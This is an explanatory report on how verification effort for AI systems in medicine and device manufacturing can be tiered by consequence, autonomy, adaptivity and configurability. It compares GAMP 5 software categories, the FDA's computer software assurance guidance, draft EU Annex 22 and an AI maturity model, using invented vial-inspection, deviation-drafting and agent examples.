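# Proportionate assurance tiers for AI systems: matching verification effort to autonomy, configurability and consequence

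## What an assurance tier is and what it can be based on

An assurance tier is a category that sets the minimum checks a system must undergo before people rely on it, or the minimum safeguards it must have. In a low tier, a company might review the supplier and run a short test. In a high tier, it might bring in independent testers, attack the system on purpose and monitor it for as long as it runs. For artificial intelligence (AI), it is difficult to choose what should decide the tier. The tier could depend on the damage a failure would do, the system's freedom to act, its capacity to go on learning, how easily users can alter it, or the ability of the underlying model. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and aircraft have chosen differently from one another and from the companies that build the most advanced models, and several of these schemes are changing in 2026.

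ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The claim must be a true-or-false statement that sets limits, under stated conditions, on some property of the system and on how uncertain that property may be. "The inspection camera works well" is not a claim because it sets no such limits. "On this line, under this lighting, the camera misses fewer than one cracked vial in a thousand" would qualify if it also stated a level of confidence. ISO adds that people will want stronger grounds the more they depend on a system.

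Verification effort is the work of producing those grounds: testing, analysis, review, documentation and monitoring. Many fields divide this work into verification and validation. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's handbook on analysis, defines verification as checking that a piece of work meets its specification, and validation as checking that it suits its intended purpose. A camera can meet its specification and still be unsuitable if whoever wrote the specification forgot that the vials arrive wet. This report uses "verification effort" for both kinds of checking, though pharmaceutical companies tend to call the whole exercise validation.

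### Why organisations sort systems into tiers

An assurance tier sets in advance how much evidence a system needs. A company with three systems should probably judge each one from scratch. With three hundred, that becomes a large job, and two assessors will reach different answers about near-identical tools. Project teams with a deadline can also argue about how much testing is enough. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), who piloted their evaluation method *EnterpriseVal* in a global bank, complain that firms' internal teams choose their thresholds after the fact.

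Most people who addressed the issue in comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wanted obligations to scale with risk. NTIA agreed in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) that tiers help keep expectations proportionate. One commenter proposed a "baseline plus" arrangement, with minimum duties for every model and application and extra duties for the riskier ones.

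The drawback of tiers is that they are coarse. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) repeats Ebers's criticism that the risk tiers in the European Union's AI Act are predefined and rigid, and objects that risk-based rules in several jurisdictions never state in numbers what risk is acceptable. That is a real gap, but a tier alone cannot fill it, because a tier sets only how much evidence to gather. Somebody still has to decide how good the results must be. Ali and colleagues made that decision separately at the bank. However much testing their tool for drafting credit memos received, it had to keep unsupported sentences under 5% and citation precision above 70%. The best model had 1.6% unsupported sentences and 88% citation precision.

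### Proportionality and its two errors

Proportionality means that verification effort should match risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this principle to the software that manufacturers use to make medical devices and run their quality systems. It states in its non-binding guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (issued 3 February 2026), that the burden of validation should be "no more than necessary to address the risk".

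An organisation can break the principle by accepting a dangerous system on thin evidence or by spending months testing a harmless one. Two examples from the FDA show how a small difference between systems can change how much testing is needed. In the first, software automatically orders and delivers materials to the production floor, and a qualified person checks them before use. A mix-up would be a quality problem, but the person should catch it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, the software also does the checking. A mix-up could then foreseeably make a device unsafe, so the manufacturer has to match its testing to the harm the device could do. Applying the same level of testing to both systems would either undertest the second or waste effort on the first.

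Too little testing is harder to notice than too much, because excess testing shows up in a budget while missing testing may not show up until something goes wrong. AI makes this worse. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, warn that a plausible final answer can conceal bad retrieval, biased evidence or a human review step that does not work. This is a reason to lean towards more evidence when in doubt, but not to put everything in the top tier, which is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives very uncertain estimates of the cost of outside audits of leading AI companies at four levels of assurance. The lowest might cost $300,000 to $600,000, the next $1 million or more, and the upper two several million dollars a year.

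Factors other than risk can also justify more work. The Government Analysis Function's list includes the novelty of a method, its complexity, and how heavily a decision relies on that one piece of analysis. The list also includes the resources available. A limited budget may well restrict how much testing happens, but it does not make a dangerous system safer.

### Four properties that vary independently

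Consequence is how bad the credible outcomes of a failure are, including how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo the harm. It can differ between systems that use the same technology. In the bank pilot, one language-model system drafted credit memos and another reworked internal procedure documents, both for people to edit. Ali and colleagues put the memo system one consequence level higher, at the level for systems that alter records or decisions.

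Action autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. The FDA's two restocking systems differ in this respect. The wrong material would do the same damage inside a device in either case, so removing the human check makes the worst outcome more likely but not more severe.

Adaptivity is how far a system changes its own behaviour in use by learning. A program that scores the feasibility of clinical trials could relearn its scoring rule every night and still only display a number to a planner, which would be high adaptivity with almost no action autonomy. Burugupalli and colleagues nevertheless place "self-updating feasibility scoring" at the top of a ten-step ladder of agent autonomy, above agents that plan and carry out whole workflows. There is a case for demanding a lot of evidence about a system that keeps changing, because old test results stop describing it, but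 a single ladder does not distinguish this problem from unsupervised action.

Autonomy is easily confused with adaptiveness because the word "autonomy" has been used for both. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, uses "autonomy" to mean some independence from human involvement and "adaptiveness" to mean self-learning during use. In 2022, writers for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) used "autonomy" to mean a system's ability to update itself automatically. By the summer of 2026, ISPE was publishing work that treats autonomy and adaptiveness as separate scales. Anyone comparing documents from this period has to check which meaning of "autonomy" each one uses.

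Configurability is how far a user or supplier can change a system's behaviour after its original testing, through settings, prompts, tools, further training or new code. An ordinary spreadsheet is highly configurable but has neither of the previous two properties. In an FDA example, a manufacturer that types time and temperature readings from a curing process into a spreadsheet may need little beyond a supplier check and a correct installation. If the same manufacturer writes a custom formula to calculate whether the process is performing properly, more validation may be necessary because the software vendor never tested that formula.

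Someone who wants a single tier has to combine such properties, and the rule for combining them matters as much as the scales. Ali and colleagues score autonomy *a* from 0 to 4 and consequence *c* from 1 to 4, then take the average and round up:

E = ⌈(a + c) / 2⌉

The result, from 1 to 4, determines what evidence is required. Level 1 requires graders to check at least 100 units of output, such as sentences or tasks. Level 2 adds repeated runs and a measure of agreement between graders, and level 3 adds a test of whether the system succeeds on every one of at least four attempts. Level 4 adds deliberate attacks, independent validation and monitoring in use. The formula is meant to prevent a drafting assistant from escaping scrutiny because it "only drafts", but it only partly succeeds because low autonomy can still offset high consequence. A question-answering assistant with no autonomy and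 the highest consequence gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2, while an agent with the most autonomy, doing internal work that anyone can reverse, gets 2.5, which rounds up to 3.

Burugupalli and colleagues multiply instead. They give the agent a base score from 1 to 10 for what it does, then scale it up if its actions are hard to reverse, its workings are hard to inspect, or patients are at stake. Multiplying can still rate a high-stakes use too low. A tool that only summarises text starts at 2, and use in direct patient care triples this to 6, which is only "moderate" if nothing else raises it. So they add a floor that rates any system involved in direct patient care as at least "very high" risk, whatever its score. The floor is sounder than the multipliers, which they call illustrative, because it does not depend on getting those numbers right.

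### Capability belongs to a model, consequence to a use

A tier could also be based on capability, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the range of tasks an AI system can perform and how competently it can perform them. A developer can measure many capabilities of a model before anyone has decided how to use it. A developer can assess consequence only after someone specifies a use, because the same model, with the same test scores, may suggest pet names or calculate a child's medicine doses.

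*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. Whether a model that is good at finding software flaws leads to harm depends on who uses it, against which targets, and how well those targets defend themselves. Tests that leave out these interactions can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

How often a system fails depends on its working context as well as its capability. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) compared weak, mid-level and strong agents across different working contexts, with about 1,667 turns in each combination. Carefully engineered context cut the defect rate of the mid-level agents from 49.79% to 0.54%, while strong agents without that context had defects in 48.98% of turns. Weak agents still failed in 52.13% of turns with the engineered context, which suggests that some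 minimum capability is necessary. These figures don't measure consequence, and a defect rate of half a percent might be acceptable for sorting support tickets but unacceptable for releasing medicines.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, take the point further. Their best example is a phishing email whose text may be an ordinary request to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so no test of the model can separate good requests of this kind from bad ones. They allow some exceptions, such as a model that outputs memorised copyrighted text, and say their argument, which is mainly about misuse, applies less strongly to accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. The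 reply seems right about tiers. If a model could help someone build a weapon, its developer has reason to act before the first customer has described a use, whereas an assessor can judge a model that reads warehouse labels almost entirely by its use.

### Products, uses, models and actions

An organisation can therefore assign tiers to whole software products or to their individual features. Classifying products is simple to administer, because the company can list them and give each a label. But a single label for the spreadsheet would be too strict for the temperature log or too lax for the formula. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess individual features and functions according to their intended use, although software with only one intended use can be assessed as a whole.

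Intended use means the documented task, users, inputs and setting for which a system is assured. The European Commission based its original AI Act proposal largely on uses. RTAU's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes that draft as placing no restrictions on spam filters, imposing transparency duties on chatbots, requiring formal assessment of certain systems in education and law enforcement, and banning social scoring. Ali and colleagues also classify the use, but they test a frozen configuration that includes the prompts, tools and human reviewers. They treat one model under two review arrangements as two systems, and they require a new evaluation after any change to the configuration.

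A tier assigned to a model covers every later use. NTIA described this as a second kind of tiering and pointed to the US executive order then in force, which required developers of certain unusually capable models to make disclosures to the government. This takes less effort than assessing each use separately, but the assessor has to work without knowing how the model will be used.

The narrowest choice is to classify a single action. For example, an agent might be free to read a record but need approval to change it. This focuses effort on the actions that could cause harm, but a series of acceptable steps can still produce a bad result. Specialists interviewed by Burugupalli and colleagues described how this could happen when agents choose hospitals for a clinical trial. One component could read the trial's requirements correctly and another could retrieve the right enrolment history, but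 if the hand-off between them omits each hospital's current capacity, the final ranking will be misleading. Testers therefore have to check the whole process as well as each step.

### Three systems and their clinical twins

Schemes built on such different foundations are hard to compare in the abstract. Three invented systems from medicine manufacturing make it easier.

System A is an image classifier on a line that fills glass vials with an injectable drug. A camera photographs each vial, the classifier labels it cracked or intact, and the line ejects those labeled cracked without waiting for a person. The classifier is a static model, meaning its parameters do not change during use. If it misses a crack, a contaminated vial may reach a patient, and if it labels an intact vial cracked, the company loses a good vial.

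System B is a language model that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own records. It drafts assessments of whether a product was harmed by a deviation, which is a departure from an approved manufacturing procedure or limit, such as a cold store warming up overnight. A human reviewer corrects the draft and makes the decision. The system cannot act on a batch directly, but it can still cause harm if a fluent draft leaves out an important fact and the reviewer does not notice.

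System C is an agent, a language model that uses tools to plan and carry out a series of steps. It investigates deviations, queries the company's databases, and places or lifts holds, which stop batches from moving on towards patients. A mistaken hold delays a medicine, which is serious if supplies are short, and lifting a hold by mistake can let a defective batch leave the building.

Each system has a clinical counterpart that uses roughly the same technology but can cause harm in a different way. System A's counterpart is a frozen classifier that flags suspected disease on medical scans, System B's is an assistant that drafts assessments for clinicians to check, and System C's is an agent that searches a patient's records and orders tests. An error in the factory passes through a product, often through further checks, and may affect everyone who receives the batch, whereas an error in the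 clinic concerns one known patient and may take effect within the hour. The rules can also differ between settings. The FDA's February 2026 guidance covers software used to make medical devices but not software functions that are themselves medical devices.

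## GAMP: software categories based on configurability

ISPE publishes Good Automated Manufacturing Practice (GAMP), a set of guides to checking the computer systems that drug and device companies use in regulated work. The main guide, GAMP 5, sorts software largely by how much a customer can change what it does, which makes it a good test of configurability as a basis for tiers.

GAMP is guidance, not law. *Understanding and Interpreting the New GAMP 5 Software Categories* (McDowall, 2009) traces it to British volunteers who wanted to control suppliers of process equipment in the early 1990s. McDowall notes that a company may depart from GAMP if it thinks carefully and documents its risk management. The binding rules are more general. US drug regulations, for example, require manufacturers to check a computer's inputs and outputs for accuracy, to a degree that depends on the system's complexity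 and reliability. GAMP helps companies plan how to meet such rules, and the FDA lists GAMP 5 as a resource in its guidance on device manufacturers' software. ISPE sells the full text, so the public knows its contents mainly through articles by ISPE's writers and by practitioners such as McDowall.

### The four categories

GAMP 5 numbers its categories 1, 3, 4 and 5. Category 1 is infrastructure, such as operating systems, databases and antivirus tools. Category 3 covers products that a company uses as installed. The company can choose a printer or create user accounts, but it does not change how the software does its job. Category 4 covers products that a company configures to fit its own process, and Category 5 covers software written for one company's needs, including spreadsheet macros.

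Category 2 was firmware, the software built into an instrument. GAMP 5 dropped it in 2008 because firmware ranges from fixed instructions to programs that users write, and the other categories could cover both. McDowall advised laboratories to keep Category 2 for simple instruments such as balances, where only a service engineer can change the chip. At the time, the US Pharmacopeia asked laboratories only to qualify such instruments, a lighter check that they work as intended, whereas GAMP 5 seemed to require full validation. McDowall made an exception for dispensers that users can program, and told laboratories to treat each user's routine as Category 5.

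A product's category depends on how a company uses it. McDowall worked on validating a mass spectrometry program that was Category 3 where the laboratory used it as installed and Category 4 where the laboratory had configured electronic signatures.

The amount of work rises with the category. The table follows McDowall's 2009 article and *Understanding and Interpreting the GAMP 5 Life Cycle Models for Software* (McDowall, 2010).

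| Category | Conventional example | Typical verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Operating system | Record the version, supplier and location; confirm correct installation; show that it works |
| 3. Non-configured product | Instrument software used as installed | Write user requirements; install; test against those requirements |
| 4. Configured product | Laboratory system for tracking samples and results | Category 3 work, plus a specification of the configuration, checks of the settings and tests of the configured process |
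| 5. Custom application | Purpose-written program or macro | User requirements; functional, design and module specifications; tests of modules, of the whole system and by users |

Much of the increase makes up for missing supplier evidence. In Category 3, the supplier has specified, written and tested the program, so the customer can concentrate on the functions it uses. A custom program has no such history, and McDowall considers it the most likely to contain bugs and omissions. But he has never seen all four levels of specification in practice, even at commercial software companies he audited. Where a company adds its own macros to a configured product, he combines the Category 4 and Category 5 life cycles.

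This arrangement gives people a reason to put software in a lower category. McDowall says many spectroscopists argue for Category 3 over Category 4 because Category 3 means less work.

### Why the category does not settle the effort

McDowall likes the categories because they have a risk assessment built in. But that assessment mostly concerns the chance of a defect and takes little account of the damage a defect could cause. A macro that sorts the staff training rota would be Category 5, while an unmodified program that decides whether a batch is sterile could be Category 3.

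GAMP 5 therefore also weighs risks to patient safety, product quality and data integrity. *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* (Wyn and Clark, 2023) calls the software category "just one factor". Companies should also scale their work to the system's effect on regulated activities, its complexity, its novelty and its technology. The sterility program could then get far more testing than the rota macro, although the company still has to judge how much more.

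Wyn and Clark add that most systems combine components from different categories and that Categories 3 to 5 form a continuum. The idea predates the second edition, which ISPE published in 2022. McDowall described the continuum in 2009, and *Harmonizing USP 1058 GAMP*, in Pharmaceutical Engineering, says these categories have "no absolute boundaries". Laboratories still use the category labels, and a 2026 Spectroscopy article explains how a supplier's testing can reduce a laboratory's own testing of Category 4 spectrometer software.

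The second edition kept GAMP's framework and updated the practices around it. Six new appendices cover infrastructure, critical thinking, iterative software development, software tools, blockchain and, in Appendix D11, artificial intelligence and machine learning. The edition also encourages testers to explore a system without a script, and to keep records in software tools where these work better than formal documents.

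### What Appendix D11 and the AI guide add

Appendix D11 gives companies guidance on making machine learning fit for regulated use. *Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning* (Staib, Williams and Wyn, 2023) treats the model as a subsystem inside an ordinary computer system. Access controls and reports go through conventional validation, while the model has its own cycle, in which developers choose performance measures, prepare data, train and tune the model, and test it on data they kept out of training. After release they monitor it and put any retraining through change control. Some models give different answers to identical inputs, so the test set must be large enough for summary scores to stay meaningful from run to run.

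Their case study shows why the data needs so much attention. A developer built a program to mark early tooth decay on dental X-rays, starting with 130 images from one practice. The prototype did badly on X-rays from other sites. The developer then gathered images from ten practices, had specialist radiologists mark them, and held back 20% for the final test. In a later clinical study, dentists using the product found 75.8% of early decay, compared with 44.3% for dentists without it. A review of the prototype's settings or code would probably have missed its weakness, because the problem was the source of its images.

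Industrial practice can be cruder. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that medical device companies validate inspection models under Appendix D11 as locked "black boxes", using traditional methods such as the V-model, which pairs each level of specification with a matching level of tests. They aren't required to monitor a model after deployment, and some don't keep the images. A company that ran the vial classifier this way might be unable to find out later which kinds of crack the classifier had missed.

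In July 2025, ISPE followed the appendix with a separate 290-page AI guide ($975 for non-members). *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025) says the guide expands on Appendix D11, including its treatment of dynamic systems, which keep learning in use. The guide adds material on assessing AI suppliers, governing data and models, testing for robustness and fairness, monitoring with live data, and handling attacks and incidents. ISPE (2025) describes the approach as suitable for standard and configurable products as well as custom applications, which is hard to reconcile with any rule that all AI is custom software.

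### Does a trained model belong in any category?

The vial classifier learned to identify cracked vials from example images, not from a setting someone chose or a rule a programmer wrote. The GAMP categories distinguish settings from custom code, so it isn't obvious which category fits such a model.

Automation Inside's *GAMP 5 and AI* puts AI systems in Category 5 outright, and there is a good case for this. A classifier that a company trained on its own vials exists nowhere else, so no other customer has found its faults, and a supplier's tests of the underlying software are weak evidence that the classifier works. If a company must pick one category for the whole system, the safest choice is the one that requires the most verification.

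Category 5 calls for roughly the right amount of scrutiny for AI but leaves out much of the work needed. TechnoLynx's *GAMP Software Categories*, a vendor's guide, lists design specifications, code review and unit testing among the Category 5 requirements. For a neural network, code review mostly covers the program that trained it. A team could complete every item and still not know how the classifier handles wet vials. According to Sonawane and Baviskar's *Risk-Based Validation of Software, Automation and Artificial intelligence in Pharmaceuticals*, requirements for AI must cover learning goals and data quality, performance tests must show that the model generalises to real conditions, and change control must cover retraining.

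A team can add that content within a traditional process. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* describes a South African system for assessing the quality risks of generic medicines. Its developers followed GAMP 5's V-model but judged accuracy by comparing the tool with expert assessors' risk weightings.

TechnoLynx prefers to classify each component separately. In its example of a visual inspection system, the machine-learning framework is Category 1, a pre-trained model architecture is Category 3 or 4, and training on the facility's own data is Category 5. This matches the second edition's advice about mixed systems, and it means a company doesn't have to write design specifications for a framework it didn't develop.

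Language models are harder to divide into the supplier's part and the company's part. Once a company has fine-tuned its deviation-drafting assistant, the two no longer exist separately, and only experiments can show how much of the supplier's evidence still applies. A language model used exactly as supplied arguably meets the definition of Category 3, although no specification covers most of what it might write. Rewriting the prompt looks like a small configuration change but can alter the output as much as new code would.

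For these reasons, some writers give the categories a smaller role or replace them. A post on the Google Cloud Community site proposes classifying systems by model complexity, explainability and autonomy, because a probabilistic system will sometimes be wrong and an assessor should therefore ask what the error would do and whether a person would see it first. Staib and colleagues tie the rigour of validation to intended use, including the level of human involvement and the seriousness of the patient's condition. Intended use is the better starting point for AI, but component categories remain useful for deciding which tests a company can leave to its supplier.

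### A maturity model designed for AI

An ISPE working group from Germany, Austria and Switzerland tried a new classification. Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *AI Maturity Model for GxP Application*, place each system on two scales and read off a validation level from I to VI. ("GxP" is shorthand for the industry's various good-practice rules.)

Erdmann and colleagues call the first scale "control design". At stage 1 the system runs alongside the normal process without affecting it. At stage 2 an operator must approve its output, and at stage 3 it runs automatically but an operator can override it. A stage 4 system checks itself and stops when, for example, its inputs fall outside the expected range. A stage 5 system also corrects itself. In 2022 they knew of no system in pharmaceutical production at stage 4 or 5.

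The second scale uses "autonomy" in the older ISPE sense of self-updating, so its lower stages measure adaptivity. Stage 0 systems don't use machine learning. At stage 1 the model stays locked until people retrain it, and at stage 2 the system alerts them when retraining may be due. At stage 3 the system largely retrains itself and a person verifies the retraining. Moving from stage 1 to stage 3 therefore changes who or what starts and carries out the retraining, but does not affect whether the system can reject a vial without approval. At stage 4 the system learns by itself towards a measurable goal. At stage 5 it has no clear metric and determines its own strategy.

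The written descriptions of the levels, together with a six-step example, give the following grid. Rows show control design and columns show "autonomy".

| | 0: no machine learning | 1: locked, people retrain | 2: system signals need to retrain | 3: automated retraining, person verifies | 4: learns towards a set goal | 5: sets its own strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: runs in parallel** | I | I | I | I | I | I |
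| **2: operator approves** | II | III | IV | IV | VI | VI |
| **3: operator can override** | II | III | IV | IV | VI | VI |
| **4: controls itself** | II | III? | V? | V | VI | VI |
| **5: corrects itself** | II? | III? | V? | V? | VI | VI |

Question marks mark cells where the wording suggests a level but does not settle it. For instance, a system that corrects itself by changing its own weights can hardly also be locked. Erdmann and colleagues also draw the levels as a diagram, and anyone applying the model should check these cells against it.

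Level I requires no validation, and level II requires ordinary validation. Level III adds a justification for the choice of model, checks on training data and on the trained model, monitoring of inputs, and procedures for retraining. Level IV adds monitoring of the model's quality in use and, depending on the control design, validation of the human role. Level V adds periodic retests, proof that the system's self-control works, and sample checks of its output. For level VI, the working group was still developing a method.

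A weakness of the locked column is that it puts a drafting assistant whose every output needs approval at level III along with an agent that can lift a hold by itself, as long as neither one's model changes in use. The company may add sample checks if the process is critical, but the level doesn't require them. By contrast, adding a "consider retraining" alert to a locked model raises it to level IV in the working group's example, even though people still do the retraining. Stage 1 also assumes that identical inputs always produce identical outputs, but a frozen language model can give different outputs if it picks its words partly at random.

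Skipping validation at Level I also calls for some caution. Erdmann and colleagues warn that when a system gives advice alongside the normal process for a long time, operators may start using its results to justify decisions. The system then affects the product, so the reason for skipping validation no longer applies.

The grid has no scale for consequence. Erdmann and colleagues leave AI-specific risk assessment to other work, and *AI Governance and QA Framework* (Altrabsheh, Heitmann and Lochbronner, 2022) supplies part of it. The framework calls for assessing how a wrong result could affect a patient, a user or the organisation, and for safeguards proportionate to those effects. It also calls for a team independent of the developers to assess each version before release.

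### The FDA's alternative: sort by process risk

The FDA's guidance on software assurance starts from consequence, so its method makes a useful comparison with GAMP's, although the guidance would not govern the vial line, which fills a drug. The FDA finalised it in September 2025 as *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025) and replaced it with a new version in February 2026. The new version aligns the guidance with a quality regulation that took effect the same month, according to Medmarc's *FDA's Software Assurance Guidance Emphasizes Risk Management*.

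A manufacturer first decides whether a software function is part of production or the quality system, which email usually isn't. The manufacturer then asks what would happen if the function failed. The FDA considers the process risk high if failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, and "not high" otherwise. A failure, such as a power cut, can be foreseeable without being likely. Software that inspects products and decides whether they are acceptable, with little or no human review, is generally high risk, while software that routes complaints or logs data for review generally isn't.

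For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests scripted tests, perhaps combined with unscripted ones. For other functions, unscripted testing may be enough. In one example, a manufacturer builds a spreadsheet to graph records of defective products. Separate inspections already stop those products from being shipped, so a short exploratory test is enough. The tester types text into a number field, gets an error, adds a rule that blocks text, and tests again.

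GAMP's categories could rank the same tools in the opposite order from the FDA. A home-made spreadsheet can be Category 5 if it is complex enough, while an off-the-shelf inspection program used without changes is Category 3. The FDA would be more worried about the inspection program if no one checks its decisions. A manufacturer has reason to ask both how likely a hidden defect is and what it would do. The two schemes have become more similar, and Wyn and Clark say GAMP's second edition applies ideas from the FDA's work on software assurance.

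The FDA includes AI tools in the guidance and applies the same risk test to them as to other software. This avoids the argument about Category 5, since an inspection function is high risk whether it runs on written rules or a trained model. But it doesn't settle how to test the model. The scripted and unscripted methods come from a general software-testing standard, and a person exploring a classifier by hand could easily miss an error that occurs once in a thousand images.

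Human review lowers the risk in this scheme, but the risk also depends on what the software does. The FDA considers a function that only collects process data for review lower risk than one that judges whether a product is acceptable before a person reviews it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that proposes "no effect on the product" needs more evidence than one that only gathers the records. The European Union's draft Annex 22 would exclude language models from critical manufacturing uses.

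## Draft EU Annex 22: limits based on the type of model

Draft Annex 22 is a proposed addition to the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for companies that make medicines for the European market. GAMP's categories determine how much checking a company's software needs. Under Annex 22, a company would first have to identify the type of model in its software, and it could not use some types for critical work, however well it had tested them.

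According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, an inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft in cooperation with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. The public could comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The text was still a draft when Pharmaceutical Online published *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* on 4 November 2026, and the drafters had spent part of that year reconsidering the draft's central rule. The requirements below are from the July 2025 version.

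### The scope rule

Under the consultation text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a manufacturer would work through four questions.

1. Did the system learn its function from data? If programmers wrote its rules, only the existing Annex 11 on computerised systems applies.
2. Is the use critical, meaning that it has a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity? If not, the annex does not apply, except that qualified staff must take responsibility for whether a generative model's outputs are suitable.
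3. Is the model static? A model that keeps learning during use should not do critical work.
4. Do identical inputs always give identical outputs? If they might not, the model should not do critical work either.

Draft Annex 22 then adds that, "following the above", generative AI and large language models are also out of scope and should not be used in critical applications. It gives no other reason.

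A deterministic model can output a probability rather than a definite answer. If the vial classifier gives a photograph a 93% chance of showing a crack, it is deterministic as long as it always gives that same photograph 93%. A company may still retrain a static model, provided it does so outside production and evaluates whether the new version needs another test.

The second question matters a great deal, but the draft annex never defines "direct impact". ISPE (2025) complained in its consultation response that companies might apply the annex too widely out of caution. Companies could also apply it too narrowly. For example, a company could argue that its deviation-drafting assistant has only an indirect impact because a person makes the decision, and an inspector could reply that the person knows the case mainly through the assistant's draft.

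Action autonomy does not affect the third and fourth questions. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. The draft excludes an agent built on a language model from critical uses because of the language model, whether the agent can lift a hold on a batch or only read records. The agent's powers could matter only in deciding whether the use is critical.

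### Evidence for an admitted model

The vial classifier passes all four questions, so its owner would move on to the evidence. First, someone who knows the process well describes the intended use, including common and rare variations in what the camera will photograph, which might include wet glass, glare and hairline cracks. This expert has to approve the description before acceptance testing starts.

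Where it makes sense, the company also divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect, because an overall score can hide poor performance on one of them. If hairline cracks make up 5% of the cracks in the test set, a classifier that misses every hairline crack can still find 95% of all cracks.

The expert then chooses the performance measures and the pass marks, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The company therefore needs to know how well its current process works, but Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. On a vial line, a company could measure it by mixing known cracked vials in with good ones and counting how many the inspectors catch. Measuring it would be much harder for written assessments of deviations, where experts may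 disagree about the right answer. ISPE wanted to require the comparison only where a direct one is possible, which seems reasonable, though it would leave some systems without this minimum.

The test data should cover the full range of the intended use, and the company should verify the labels, perhaps with several experts. Each subgroup needs enough examples for adequate statistical confidence; a later section discusses how many. Draft Annex 22 discourages the use of generative AI to create test data.

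The draft's rules are strictest about keeping test data independent. If a company splits its data into training and test sets, the developers must never have had access to the test set, and the system holding it must log who opens or changes it. Vials used in training should not normally be reused in the final test. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model, but a company too small to arrange this can pair such a person with a colleague who hasn't seen the data. ISPE accepts the principle but wanted most of the detail deleted because it considered it hard to apply. The detail serves a good purpose, because a developer who has seen the test vials can unintentionally tune the model to them.

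During testing, the system should also record which features of an input led to each result. Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each feature contributed, and a heat map can mark the most important part of a photograph. A reviewer checks these features before approving the test, and might find that the classifier is responding to a reflection that happens to appear beside most of the cracked vials. The accuracy score would not show this if the test photographs contained the same reflection.

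The system should log a confidence score for each classification where it can, and the company should consider having it return "undecided" when the score is very low. This would cost little on the vial line, where the company could eject every undecided vial.

After release, change control covers the model, the surrounding system, the process and the physical objects in front of the camera. If the company changed its glass supplier, it would have to consider a retest and fully justify any decision to skip it. The company also has to look for unauthorised changes, check performance regularly in case something like the lighting has changed, and measure whether the inputs are drifting from those it tested.

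### Less testing in exchange for human review

Two clauses let a company test a model less when the model only informs a person's decision. The company must then set out that person's responsibility in the description of intended use, monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the person's review. The person may need to check every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had. The draft does not specify how much testing a given amount of review can replace.

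Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, considers human review the harder part of this trade, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. One of his clients had built a tool that read deviation reports and proposed risk ratings, which the quality team then approved. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, but when Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site never received anything above medium. The model had been trained on data from a factory making sterile products, while this site did packaging. It rated events low or medium when the reports lacked words such as "sterile", and some of those events should have been rated high.

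Testing each site as a subgroup would probably have exposed the pattern, and monitoring whether the inputs still resembled the test inputs might have too. Reading individual reports more carefully might not have, which is a reason to be wary of cutting model testing just because a person approves every output. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

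ISPE objected to the clause on checking every output. It preferred automated monitoring that sends unusual results to an expert, so that people spend their time where it is most useful. A monitor that compared sites could have caught the packaging problem. It would help less with a fluent assessment that omits one important fact, because the text may not look unusual. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers notice particular failures, such as a made-up reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A later section covers experiments on how well reviewers catch errors.

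A company can use human review to reduce the testing of a static, deterministic model in a critical process, but the scope rule excludes language models from such processes even if a person checks every word of their output.

### Can a language model be deterministic?

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Most services choose partly at random. An operator can turn the randomness off, usually by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. If the model's parameters are also frozen, the same question should always produce the same answer.

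In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. The team asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate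 test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

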